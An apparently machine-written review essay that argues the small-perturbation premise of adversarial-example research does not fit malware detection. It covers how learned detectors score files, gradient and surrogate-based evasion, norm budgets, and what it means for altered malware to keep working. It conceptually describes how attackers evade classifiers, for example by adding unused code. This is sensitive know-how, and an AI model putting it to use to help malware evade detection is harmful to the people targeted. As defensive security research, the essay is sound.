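# Adversarial Examples and Working Malware: Why the Small-Perturbation Premise Does Not Fit

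## How learned malware detectors work and what an adversarial example is

Malware is software written to harm the people whose computers it runs on, for instance by stealing their data or encrypting their files for ransom. A malware detector is a program that labels files malicious or benign. Older detectors look for signatures, which are identifying marks that analysts have collected from known malware, so they miss anything new. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes detectors that instead learn a rule from labelled examples, in the hope that it will also hold for malware nobody has catalogued yet. Most modern anti-malware engines, including Windows Defender, rely on machine learning, according to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and colleagues, 2024).

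An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a learned model err. The term became famous through work on images, where changes too small for a person to notice cause a model to mislabel an image it had labeled correctly. Much of the later theory kept the assumption that an attacker makes only small changes, but this assumption fits malware poorly.

### From a file to a label

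A Windows program is a string of bytes of any length, but most learning methods need a fixed-length list of numbers. The first step is therefore feature extraction, in which code measures a set of the file's properties and records them in a list called the feature vector. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset for training and testing detectors, turns each file into 2,568 numbers. Some of them record the file's size and how often each byte value occurs. Others come from the header, the block that tells Windows how to load the program, or from a search for 76 pieces of text that hint at the program's behaviour. Another 88 track errors and warnings raised when a standard tool tries to parse the file. Some lists of 2,568 numbers do not correspond to any program that could exist.

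The model then turns the vector into a continuous score and typically compares that score with a threshold to get a label (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, published in 2013 and reposted in 2017). The simplest case is a linear classifier, which has one weight per feature and a threshold (Lowd and Meek, *Adversarial Learning*, 2005). For example, a toy detector might have three invented features, A, B and C, with weights of 0.3, 1 and −0.2, and a threshold of 3. A file with the vector (10, 2, 6) scores 0.3 × 10 + 1 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.8, which is above 3, so the detector labels it "malicious". Because the weight on C is negative, a high value of C counts as evidence that the file is harmless. Real detectors often use decision trees or neural networks, whose scores are not simple weighted sums, but they still turn a vector into a score and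 compare it with a threshold to get a label.

A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless programs. In their experiments, Biggio and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flagged 0.5% of harmless files, then measured how much malware got through.

Training sets the detector's weights using files with known labels. Joyce and colleagues collected 3.2 million files between September 2023 and December 2024 and labeled them using VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. They counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as benign if none did on a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded the files in between. The first 52 weeks of files are for training and the last 12 for testing, because malware changes over time and a detector has to classify files newer than its training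 data.

So the "true" label in this field is a delayed consensus of other detectors. Joyce and colleagues used the delay to build a separate test set of 6,315 files that every product passed at first but enough products later flagged to count as malware. These files are good evidence that malware gets past deployed products, but weaker evidence about attacks on learned models, because the products on VirusTotal mix signatures, hand-written rules and machine learning.

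### Reading a file and running it

The extraction step above is called static analysis because it never runs the program. Dynamic analysis runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and records its behaviour: the files it creates or deletes, the system settings it changes, the network addresses it contacts, and the memory it uses. Ling and colleagues also list features that an analyst can obtain with either method, such as the operating-system functions a program calls.

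Static detectors are common because reading a file is fast, needs no sandbox, and gives a verdict before any of the code has run. Researchers also have reason to prefer static features because they are easier to share than programs. Joyce and colleagues could not release the programs in their collection, but they could release the feature vectors, which anybody can use to train a model. They report that malware researchers have broadly adopted the EMBER format for static detection of Windows malware.

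The drawback of static features is that they describe a file's contents and give only indirect evidence of what it does. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, their history of the field, that code a program contains but never executes can change static features but does not affect a detector that relies on behaviour.

### Evasion and what the attacker knows

An attacker can interfere with a learned detector at two stages, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls training and deployment. Poisoning happens during training, for example when the attacker adds altered files to the training data. Evasion happens at deployment, when the attacker gets a detector already in use to label a malicious input as benign. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that labelling malware as benign may be the only error that matters to a defender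 in malware detection, whereas in image recognition any wrong label might count as a success for the attacker.

Writers differ in how broadly they define "adversarial example." In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use the term for any input that an attacker has built to cause a mistake, whatever the input looks like. They observe that much of the literature uses it only for a restricted, often small, alteration of an input that the model had handled correctly. NIST's wording is close to this narrower sense, since it describes adversarial examples as similar to an original sample. Malware written from scratch to evade a detector is an adversarial example in the broad sense but not the narrow one, because it has no original to resemble.

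Attackers also differ in what they know. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters (in the toy detector, the three weights and the threshold). A white-box attacker knows all four. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the output, which may be only a label or may include the score. A gray-box attacker falls anywhere between the two.

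Biggio and Roli argue that even a "black-box" attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking a malware detector at least knows its purpose, and must have some idea whether it reads files or runs them, since otherwise their changes might not affect the features it uses. An attacker can also make up for missing knowledge by training a substitute model, called a surrogate, on similar data and designing inputs to fool it. These inputs often fool the real target too, which researchers call transfer.

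Carlini and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to assume a white-box attacker. They borrow the rule from cryptography, where designers assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep only a replaceable key secret. A defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one, but the reverse does not follow.

### How tiny changes came to matter in images

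Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the name "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). According to Biggio and Roli, the team was trying to work out what image-recognising networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label, and expected that change to visibly affect the object or the background.

An image model's input is the list of pixel values, which the team scaled to between 0 and 1. For every network and every picture they tried, the search found an altered picture that was hard to tell from the original and that the network misclassified. In one set of photographs of different objects, the network labelled every altered version "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale.

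On handwritten digits, deliberately chosen alterations averaging about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times stronger left the digits barely readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The direction of a change therefore seems to matter much more than its size. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the weakness was not specific to one model.

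An attacker can find a harmful direction by computing the gradient, which lists how fast the model's score changes when each input number is raised very slightly and the others are held fixed. The gradient points in the direction that raises the score fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it fastest. For the toy detector, the gradient is just the list of weights, (0.3, 1, −0.2), so an attacker lowers the score by reducing A and B and increasing C. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so an attacker takes a step, recomputes the gradient and steps again. This method requires a score that varies smoothly. A decision tree's score changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, but an attacker can use a smooth surrogate model instead.

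*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why tiny changes suffice. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, suppose every input changes by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. These changes all raise the score, by a total of $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon = 0.007$ and $m = 0.1$, the score rises by 0.07 for a hundred inputs and by 70 for a hundred thousand. Because an image has so many pixels, changes too small to notice in any one of them can add up to a large change in the score.

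Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their method computes the gradient of the model's error once and changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error. With $\epsilon$ at 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, the change made a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. On handwritten digits, with a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The team then tried adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training process. This reduced the error rate against this particular attack to 17.9%, but the network was still highly confident when it was wrong.

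### Measuring a change and capping it

The difference between an original input and its altered version is the perturbation. To call one small, researchers need a measure of size, and they use norms. Suppose an attacker moves the toy file's vector from (10, 2, 6) to (7, 2, 10). The score drops from 3.8 to 2.1, below the threshold of 3, and the label becomes "benign". The perturbation is (−3, 0, 4), and three common norms give it three different sizes:

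- L0 counts the numbers that changed at all. Here it is 2.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squares: √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5.
- L-infinity is the largest single change. Here it is 4.

A perturbation budget is a cap on one of these sizes. With a budget of 3, this change is allowed under L0 and forbidden under the other two. A cheaper change also works: lowering B from 2 to 1 brings the score to 2.8, and its size is 1 under all three norms. (Whether any working program has either of these vectors is a separate question.)

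Image researchers mostly use L2, as Szegedy and colleagues did, or L-infinity, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, because both allow a faint change spread over the whole picture. Carlini and colleagues suggest that L0 may suit yes-or-no features better. Such a feature either flips or doesn't, so it is natural to count the flips, as L0 does.

With a norm and a budget in hand, the standard attack becomes an optimisation problem:

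$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the altered one and $y$ is the correct label. The model is $f$, $D$ measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is the budget. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The task is to find the input within the budget on which the model does worst. Averaging that worst loss over many inputs measures robustness, with a lower average meaning a more robust model.

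Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. An input found this way only just crosses the threshold, and Biggio and colleagues note that a defender could defeat it by moving the threshold slightly. An attacker who maximises the loss uses the whole budget and produces an input well past the threshold.

The cap rests on the assumption that a small enough change cannot alter what the input really is. A cat with faint noise over it is still a cat, so any other label must be an error. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the cat with a dog and claim success when the label changed.

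Solving the problem exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers run the best attacks they have and report the worst result. The reported robustness therefore depends on how strong those attacks are. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly broken most published defences. In 2025 NIST still described defences as mostly empirical, meaning that they are used because they appear to work, without proof that they do.

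### The older work on filters

The image results drew so much attention that many papers treat them as the start of the subject. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. Biggio has an interest in saying so because he wrote some of the earlier work, but the publication dates support the claim.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to a message lowers the adversary's utility, and getting the message through raises it. The adversary looks for the changes that get the message past the filter with the least loss of utility, and makes them only if the gain is greater than the loss. Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that anticipates this behaviour, and in their spam experiments it could greatly outperform an ordinary one. Their analysis assumed that each side knew everything about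 the other.

Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption a year later. Their attacker does not know the filter's weights and can only submit messages and see which ones pass, a setting later called black-box. They asked how many queries such an attacker needs to find a message that passes with close to the least possible change. For linear filters with yes-or-no features, where every change counts equally, they proved that the attacker can find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without working out the whole filter. The number of queries required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

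Biggio and colleagues first applied gradient-based attacks to malware in 2013, when they tested detectors of malicious PDF documents. They used gradients to lower the detector's score while limiting how far a sample could move from the original, and image researchers soon did much the same. Common kinds of classifier, including neural networks, were easy to evade, even when the attacker had to work from a surrogate trained on a small sample. Biggio and Roli describe this paper and that of Szegedy and colleagues as parallel discoveries, the first from studying how secure detectors are and the second from studying what neural networks learn.

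The older papers also limited the attacker's changes, but for a different reason. In Lowd and Meek's account, the spammer starts with the email that makes the best sales pitch, and every change makes it sell a little worse. The spammer therefore keeps the changes few to protect sales, whether or not anyone could notice them.

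## The small-perturbation premise and why it does not fit malware

Lowd and Meek's spammer makes few changes because each one loses him sales. Image researchers give two other reasons for the perturbation budget: a small change preserves the true label, and a person would not notice it. They seldom separate these reasons, because a small enough change to a picture usually satisfies both. Neither reason applies to malware, where a small change does not necessarily preserve the true label and it does not matter whether a person would notice the change.

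### What the budget stands for in images

Testing a model on altered pictures requires the correct label for each one, and asking people to label them all would be slow. Gilmer and colleagues describe the budget as a way to spread labels, by giving any input close enough to a labelled one the same label. A computer can then score a model on any number of new inputs, provided they lie very near the labelled ones. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this critique and the 2014 paper with the panda. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 team meant norm-bounded examples as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

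Norms measure human perception badly, which weakens the appeal to what people notice. If a 100-by-100-pixel picture of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. On the 0-to-1 scale, this perturbation has an L0 size of 10,000, an L2 size of 100 and an L-infinity size of 1, the largest values possible for a picture of these dimensions, yet a person would see the same stripes. Photographs are less extreme, but Gilmer and colleagues note that for most images a one-pixel shift is subtle to the eye and large in any norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations. It also gives cases where a perturbation with a small norm greatly changes what a person sees, such as removing a few important edges.

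Raising the budget does not help, because images at the same L2 distance from an original range from nearly identical to obviously damaged. A budget large enough to allow a one-pixel shift therefore allows changes anyone would spot. What people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences, which a norm does not measure.

Much of the use of norms seems to come from habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Of those 27, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. It also tested the whole family of pixel norms and three more elaborate measures of image similarity, and warns against using any of them to define a "small change".

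### Five sets of rules for the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues asked what a real attacker is free to submit, which they call the attacker's action space, and distinguished five cases. The cases differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and in what must be true of the result.

| Action space | Starting point | What the result must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose | A person cannot tell it from the original | The panda with faint noise (a laboratory case) |
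| Content-preserving perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose | It keeps the original's content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped so that copyright software misses it |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything | It looks like a genuine input to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything | It carries a required content or payload | Spam that still delivers its advertisement, or malware that still works |
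| Unconstrained input | Anything | Nothing | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the middle cases, the distance from an original can matter very little. People watching the pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. The guards in the disguise example do not know the visitor's real face, so the disguise can differ from it by any amount if it still looks like somebody's face.

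Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should be able to name a real system that an attacker would want to attack under those rules. They found plausible examples for four of the five action spaces, but none they considered compelling for the fifth, indistinguishable changes. An attacker often benefits from being hard to notice, since the attack may stay usable for longer or be easier to deny. But an attacker who cannot succeed with an invisible change will make a visible one or start from a different input. Scenarios in other papers had the same weakness. In a popular one, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, although knocking the sign over would be easier and would work every time.

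The defence literature nevertheless used rules close to the case where the changed input must be indistinguishable from the original. Gilmer and colleagues inferred a common set of rules from well over fifty papers, in which the attacker receives a random input from the data and may change it by up to $\epsilon$ in some norm.

Their conclusion rests on a failed search for examples, so one good example would overturn it. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, support it from their experience with full access to deployed machine-learning systems that had millions of users. They concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes directly to a model's input, and that attackers are not limited to tiny changes anyway. This is informed opinion, since they give no counts of attacks, and much of their detail concerns vision systems. Only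 the second conclusion applies to malware, because malware authors do control the input directly.

A malware author controls everything about the file, which only has to deliver its payload, the part that does the harm. Gilmer and colleagues therefore place malware among the content-constrained cases. They call such inputs "payload-constrained" and note that human perception may play no part in them. The action space could include every program that compiles and delivers the payload. This description does not mention an original file, so it also covers malware written from scratch.

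By 2018 at least two defence papers had still applied the standard rules to malware. In both, the attacker starts from a malicious file in the dataset and changes a limited number of the detector's features. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that malware authors would restrict themselves in this way, because they care about a detector's features only when doing so helps them. Gilmer and colleagues object to norms only when the limits are unjustified, and they exempt an earlier spam paper that counts changes with L0 because it gives a realistic reason for counting them.

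### Label, victim and distance

The case against a small budget for malware needs three premises, and each removes something that the image case relies on.

A program is malicious because of what it does when it runs. Two files with hardly a byte in common are both ransomware if both encrypt the victim's files and demand payment. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) noted early on that a change to a program is valid only if it leaves the program's functions intact, whereas computer vision had replaced this condition with an easier one, that a person cannot tell the original and altered images apart. Malware datasets take their labels from a consensus of antivirus products rather than from watching each program run, but that consensus is still an attempt to estimate whether the program does harm.

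Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that altered malware loses little of its usefulness as the change grows, because the victim does not inspect the bytes. Spam is different because its recipient reads the text and has to find it persuasive.

The remaining premise is that the distance between two files does not reliably show whether they behave alike. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that an attacker can change every pixel of a picture to another valid colour and still have a valid picture, but changing an arbitrary byte of a program can make it crash. Swapping one system call for another can make the program read a file instead of writing one. Aryal and colleagues likewise warn that a single altered byte can stop a program from running or completely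 change what it does. *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (2020) attributes the difficulty to programs being discrete. A grey pixel can be made very slightly lighter, but no similarly small change to an instruction is sure to produce a valid one.

Large distances are just as uninformative, because a program can contain a great deal of code that never runs. As Biggio and Roli observed, such code changes static features without changing behaviour. Measuring the distance between feature vectors instead of files does not help. Unused content shifts the file size and byte frequencies recorded in the EMBER features, while a one-byte fault that stops the program may leave nearly all of the features unchanged.

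*Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, another survey, from 2020, makes the difference from images explicit in its list of assumptions. It assumes an oracle, an idealised judge that can tell whether two files have the same functionality. It adapts this idea from image research, where a person can judge whether two pictures are the same. It separately assumes that one can measure how much manipulation turns one file into another. Image researchers use the measurement in place of the judge, taking a small value as a sign that the judge would call the two pictures the same. Under the three premises, that inference does not hold for malware.

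### Two ways the budget errs

The toy detector from the previous section shows what goes wrong. It weights features A, B and C at 0.3, 1 and −0.2 and labels a file malicious if the score is above 3. The original malware has the vector (10, 2, 6) and scores 3.8. Suppose B counts components the program cannot run without, C counts items anyone can add without affecting what the program does, and a researcher allows changes of up to 3 in the L2 norm.

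As before, lowering B from 2 to 1 reduces the score to 2.8 and changes the label to "benign". This change has size 1, well within the budget, but the program no longer runs. Raising C from 6 to 11 also reduces the score to 2.8, and the program still works exactly as it did originally, but this change has size 5, which exceeds the budget.

No other budget would include the working file and exclude the broken one, because the working file's change has size 5 and the broken file's has size 1. The L-infinity norm gives the same two sizes. Under L0, both changes have size 1 because each alters a single feature, so any budget that includes one file also includes the other.

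The two errors distort a robustness test in opposite directions. A test that includes broken files counts harmless programs as evasions, because the formula from the previous section keeps the correct label $y$ fixed even when the alteration has made the program harmless. This makes the detector look weaker than it is. A test that excludes heavily changed working files misses real evasions and makes the detector look stronger than it is. These errors need not cancel, and the test does not show which is larger. A robustness figure measured within a norm budget is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a malware author can achieve.

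In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues showed how much a budget can exclude. They chose a leading defence that other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within its budget of 0.3 per pixel. When they instead changed only the background pixels, by any amount, and left the digit legible, the defence failed completely. A cruder attack, which needed no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and took a median of six attempts to cause an error. A budget large enough to permit these changes would also have included pictures of other digits. So even for images, where small-norm changes do preserve the label, no budget captured every change that left the content intact.

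### Costs, convenience and basic research

Large changes do carry risks for a malware author. A much larger file may stand out, unusual statistics may trigger a monitoring system, and an analyst who opens the file may become suspicious. Defenders may watch for drift, a shift over time in the statistics of incoming files, which gives attackers a reason, unrelated to human eyesight, to keep changes small. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) therefore studies altered feature vectors that stay close to the originals and give little sign of drift.

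A norm does not measure most of these drawbacks. An analyst looking for odd files asks whether a file resembles ordinary software, but the norm measures how far the file has moved from the original malware, which was not ordinary software either. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained an anomaly detector on harmless files only, and it flagged 34.06% of unaltered samples but only 22.72% of altered ones. Moving away from the originals had made the samples look less unusual. The samples were feature vectors, not working programs, so the result illustrates the difference between distance and oddness but does not show that real malware would behave the same way.

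Drift is a better argument for the budget, because the relevant comparison there is with earlier malware. But drift is a property of many files, so the natural limit would apply to a whole batch. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* includes a version that compares batches rather than individual files.

Changes to a program can also be measured in other units, such as file size. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) limited file growth to 5% in a test on actual programs, which directly restricts something a defender could notice. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) compares how earlier attacks kept their results plausible. Attacks on images capped a norm, while attacks on documents and programs required, for example, that a PDF still open or that code look as though a person wrote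 it.

An attacker can also decide that an attack is worth the effort. Evtimov and colleagues recommend using the work factor, an older computer security measure of how much effort an attack takes. Defenders rarely make a system unbreakable, so they try to make breaking it take more effort than it is worth. Dalvi and colleagues had modelled spammers in much the same way. A fixed budget ignores this trade-off by ruling out every change beyond a set limit and treating every change within it as effortless.

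Another defence of the budget is convenience, since changing numbers in a vector is faster than building altered programs and checking that they work. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, calls constrained changes to features an established way to approximate realistic evasion without carrying out a full attack, but acknowledges that its constraints do not guarantee that an attacker could produce the altered traffic. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) go further in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*. They accept that attackers may be unable to change every feature independently, but argue that bounded changes give a realistic upper bound on what an attacker can do and so suit a worst-case test. Alevcan and colleagues make a similar claim about their malware results.

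A simplification is safe to use when its users know which way it errs, but users of the small-perturbation premise do not. The second kind of error means that some realistic attacks lie outside the perturbation budget, so the upper-bound claim does not hold.

The experiments of Rajhans and Khawarey may also have missed the worst case, even within the budget. On a dataset of phishing websites, their model's accuracy was about 0.91 on unaltered data. With a budget of 0.3, a one-step attack reduced it to 0.30, but a ten-step attack, normally the stronger method, reduced it only to 0.72. Gilmer and colleagues call results in which a more powerful attacker appears to do less damage "hardness inversion", and treat them as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the gap to the way their scaling of the features interacts with the budget. Another possible cause is the step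 size, since ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the budget.

Even the simplified problem is hard to solve. Gilmer and colleagues point out that computing robustness within a norm budget is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. The budget does make the problem easy to state and scores easy to compare, which helps to explain why so many papers followed. But this benefit matters only if progress on the simplified problem carries over to other kinds of attack. By 2018 the best solutions for norm-bounded images did not seem to carry over. For malware, Li and colleagues found that training against norm-bounded changes did not reliably protect a detector from changes that keep the program working.

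Some researchers have begun to drop the simplification. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) lists three unrealistic assumptions in most work on evasion: attackers change features directly, features are continuous, and a norm bounds the changes. It describes attacks on features as very crude stand-ins for real rewording, and also tests detectors on malicious text paraphrased by a language model.

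Small perturbations are still a legitimate subject for research. Szegedy and colleagues were not studying security when they found them, and many later papers had no security motive either. Gilmer and colleagues accept such work, but recommend that researchers either present it as a contribution to machine learning or, if they claim a security benefit, describe a realistic attacker. In a footnote to the same paper, Goodfellow adds that small-norm research can be useful basic science with later implications for security.

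This reply justifies the research but does not support the security claim, and it is weaker for malware than for images. Small changes to images are interesting partly because they show how differently people and neural networks process the same scene. People do not perceive malware feature vectors, so small changes to them allow no such comparison, and malware detectors are used mainly for security.

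Making a model robust to small changes can also make it less accurate on unaltered inputs, as happened with many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed. This helps an attacker who alters nothing and hopes for an error, a strategy they call the test set attack. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh this loss of accuracy, and argued that researchers should approximate the conditions in which a model will operate, including how often attackers appear. In one image example that they reproduce, the defended model is the better choice only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time and attack in the assumed way. Malware detectors face attackers constantly, but the share who keep within a norm budget may be far smaller than 7.1%.

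### Norm budgets in recent malware papers

The premise persists despite the criticism. NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning describes the inputs used in evasion as often imperceptible to humans, and lists detectors of malware and malicious PDFs among the systems that researchers have evaded. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) gives altered malware as an example of evasion, but then defines the attacker's problem with a bounded norm, as one would for an image. The language of perception has also spread to descriptions of feature space, where no one perceives the changes. Rajhans and Khawarey write that a norm bound keeps changes "minimally perceptible in feature space".

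Papers from 2026 still use small budgets. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), which detects malware from the contents of a computer's memory, includes attacks with a budget of 0.02 in its robustness tests, along with changes designed for the dataset where the dataset's features permit them. Li and colleagues convert programs into images and let an attacker change each pixel by 2/255 or 8/255. They took these settings from a paper on defending image classifiers, and chose the attack partly because existing defences for their type of model all assume it. Half of the image papers in the 2019 survey had a similar reason for using norms. Li and colleagues also test against altered programs that are meant to keep working, so their conclusions do not depend on the pixel budget alone.

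Alevcan and colleagues describe each file with 30 features and rescale them so that each has a standard deviation of 1. Some features are yes-or-no flags, such as whether the file has a digital signature. If half of all files had one, the flag would have a standard deviation of 0.5 before rescaling, and a budget of 0.15 would let an attacker move it from 0 to 0.075, although a real file's flag can only be 0 or 1. They report a success rate of 52.9% for their one-step attack at this budget. That figure is the model's whole error rate on the altered test set, so it also counts harmless files labelled malicious and files that the model already got wrong. They state that they do not turn the altered vectors back into valid Windows programs, and leave attacks that do so to future work.

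These papers are only examples, so they show that the premise is still in use but not how common it is. Most of them treat the norm budget and the need for working malware separately. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) combines the two by letting the attacker make changes up to a size $\epsilon$ in some norm, with $\epsilon$ "chosen to preserve malware functionality".

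The paper does not derive $\epsilon$ from any property of programs, and the toy detector shows why that would be hard to do. A budget limits how far feature values can move, but it does not account for which of them the program depends on. The paper's one-step attack uses $\epsilon$ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on vectors of 2,381 features. If 0.5 preserves functionality, a realistic attacker has no reason to stop at 0.1, and if it does not, some of the tests break the paper's own rule.

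The defence measures how uncertain the model is about a file. When uncertainty is high, it examines additional features and rounds the existing ones more coarsely, so that small changes disappear. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi report that it cut the average attack success rate from 72.3% to 34.4%, while accuracy on unaltered files fell only from 91.4% to 91.0%. The attacks behind these figures mostly follow the norm rules, so the improvement mainly concerns altered vectors and is only indirect evidence about malware.

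Chaudhary and Doppalpudi ran a separate test with attacks that respect the Windows file format. They report that 92.4% of the altered files passed their validity checks and that 24.9% of the attacks succeeded overall. This test comes closer to requiring that the malware still work, but the checks concern the file's structure, and a program can pass all of them and still fail to do what its author intended when it runs.

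## What it means for altered malware to still work

Researchers mainly want to know whether altered malware keeps its functionality, meaning that it still carries out its malicious purpose. Most papers on evasion include this requirement but define it differently, so a file that counts as working in one paper might count as broken in another.

### Four standards of "working"

| Standard | What it requires | What can meet it and still be useless to the attacker |
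|---|---|---|
| The file parses | Software that reads the file format accepts it | A file whose code crashes at once |
| The file starts | The operating system loads it and its code begins to run | A program that has lost its harmful part |
| It behaves like the original | It does whatever the unaltered file did under the same conditions | A faithful copy of malware that never worked |
| It achieves the purpose | It does what the attacker wanted, by any means | Nothing |

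Ling and colleagues similarly distinguish between preserving a Windows malware file's format, its ability to run and its maliciousness, and warn that meeting one requirement does not guarantee the next. By maliciousness they mean the same maliciousness as the original, which could be either of the last two standards in the table. In practice, they would accept a file that behaves in a sandbox in a way basically consistent with the original.

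A file can also run without parsing cleanly. *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, by Park and Yener, describes an attack that broke some Windows programs because they used rare parts of the file format or tricks that violate its standard. Those programs ran before the attack altered them, so a strict parser could reject a file that Windows runs.

Behaving like the original is the strictest standard. If the original worked, a file that does everything it did must also start and achieve the attacker's purpose. But a file can achieve that purpose without behaving like the original. A ransomware author can rewrite the encryption routine, drop a feature that attracts attention or write a new program, and be satisfied as long as victims pay. A real attacker therefore only needs the file to achieve its purpose, which is also the standard Gilmer and colleagues had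 in mind when they called malware payload-constrained.

Researchers usually aim for the stricter standard, which treats everything the original file did as essential, because they cannot ask its author what it was for and would otherwise have to guess. This standard rejects some altered files that the attacker would have been willing to use, so a study that applies it rigorously will undercount successful attacks.

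### Why no general test exists

No tool can correctly check the strictest standard, program equivalence, for every pair of programs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, by Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, notes that the problem is undecidable in this sense. The paper treats the result as known and does not prove it, though the proof is short.

It relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Now suppose that somebody has built a perfect equivalence checker. Take any program P and any input, and write two small programs:

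- A runs P on that input, discards P's output, and then prints "done".
- B prints "done" immediately.

If P stops, A and B produce the same output. If P runs forever, A never prints anything, so its output differs from B's. We could therefore use the perfect checker on A and B to find out whether P stops. Since no procedure can do that for every P, the perfect checker cannot exist.

The same argument rules out a perfect test for malicious purpose. If A does something harmful instead of printing "done", then A is harmful exactly when P stops. (Strictly, these results concern idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many possible states, but far too many for anyone to check them all.)

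In *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Dasgupta and Osman (2021) suspect that software could determine from two files alone whether they do the same thing, because computers execute programs in a specific and non-random way. But the halting problem is undecidable even for programs without randomness. Undecidability only rules out a tool that always answers and is never wrong, so a tool could still settle many particular pairs.

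Pierazzi and colleagues therefore replace equivalence with agreement on a finite set of tests. Let $z$ be the original program, $z'$ the altered one and $\Upsilon$ a suite of automated tests. The two programs count as equivalent with respect to $\Upsilon$ if

$$[\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![z']\!]^{\tau} \quad \text{for every test } \tau \in \Upsilon,$$

where $[\![z]\!]^{\tau}$ stands for what $z$ does during test $\tau$. A typical test supplies a particular input and checks that both programs produce exactly the same output. Preserved semantics, as the paper calls this, is one of four constraints it places on attacks that alter real objects.

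With this definition, researchers can check the claim that altered malware still works, and they can decide which behavior matters. A test suite that checks only the malicious function comes close to the attacker's own standard, while one that compares every instruction the original and altered programs execute is much stricter.

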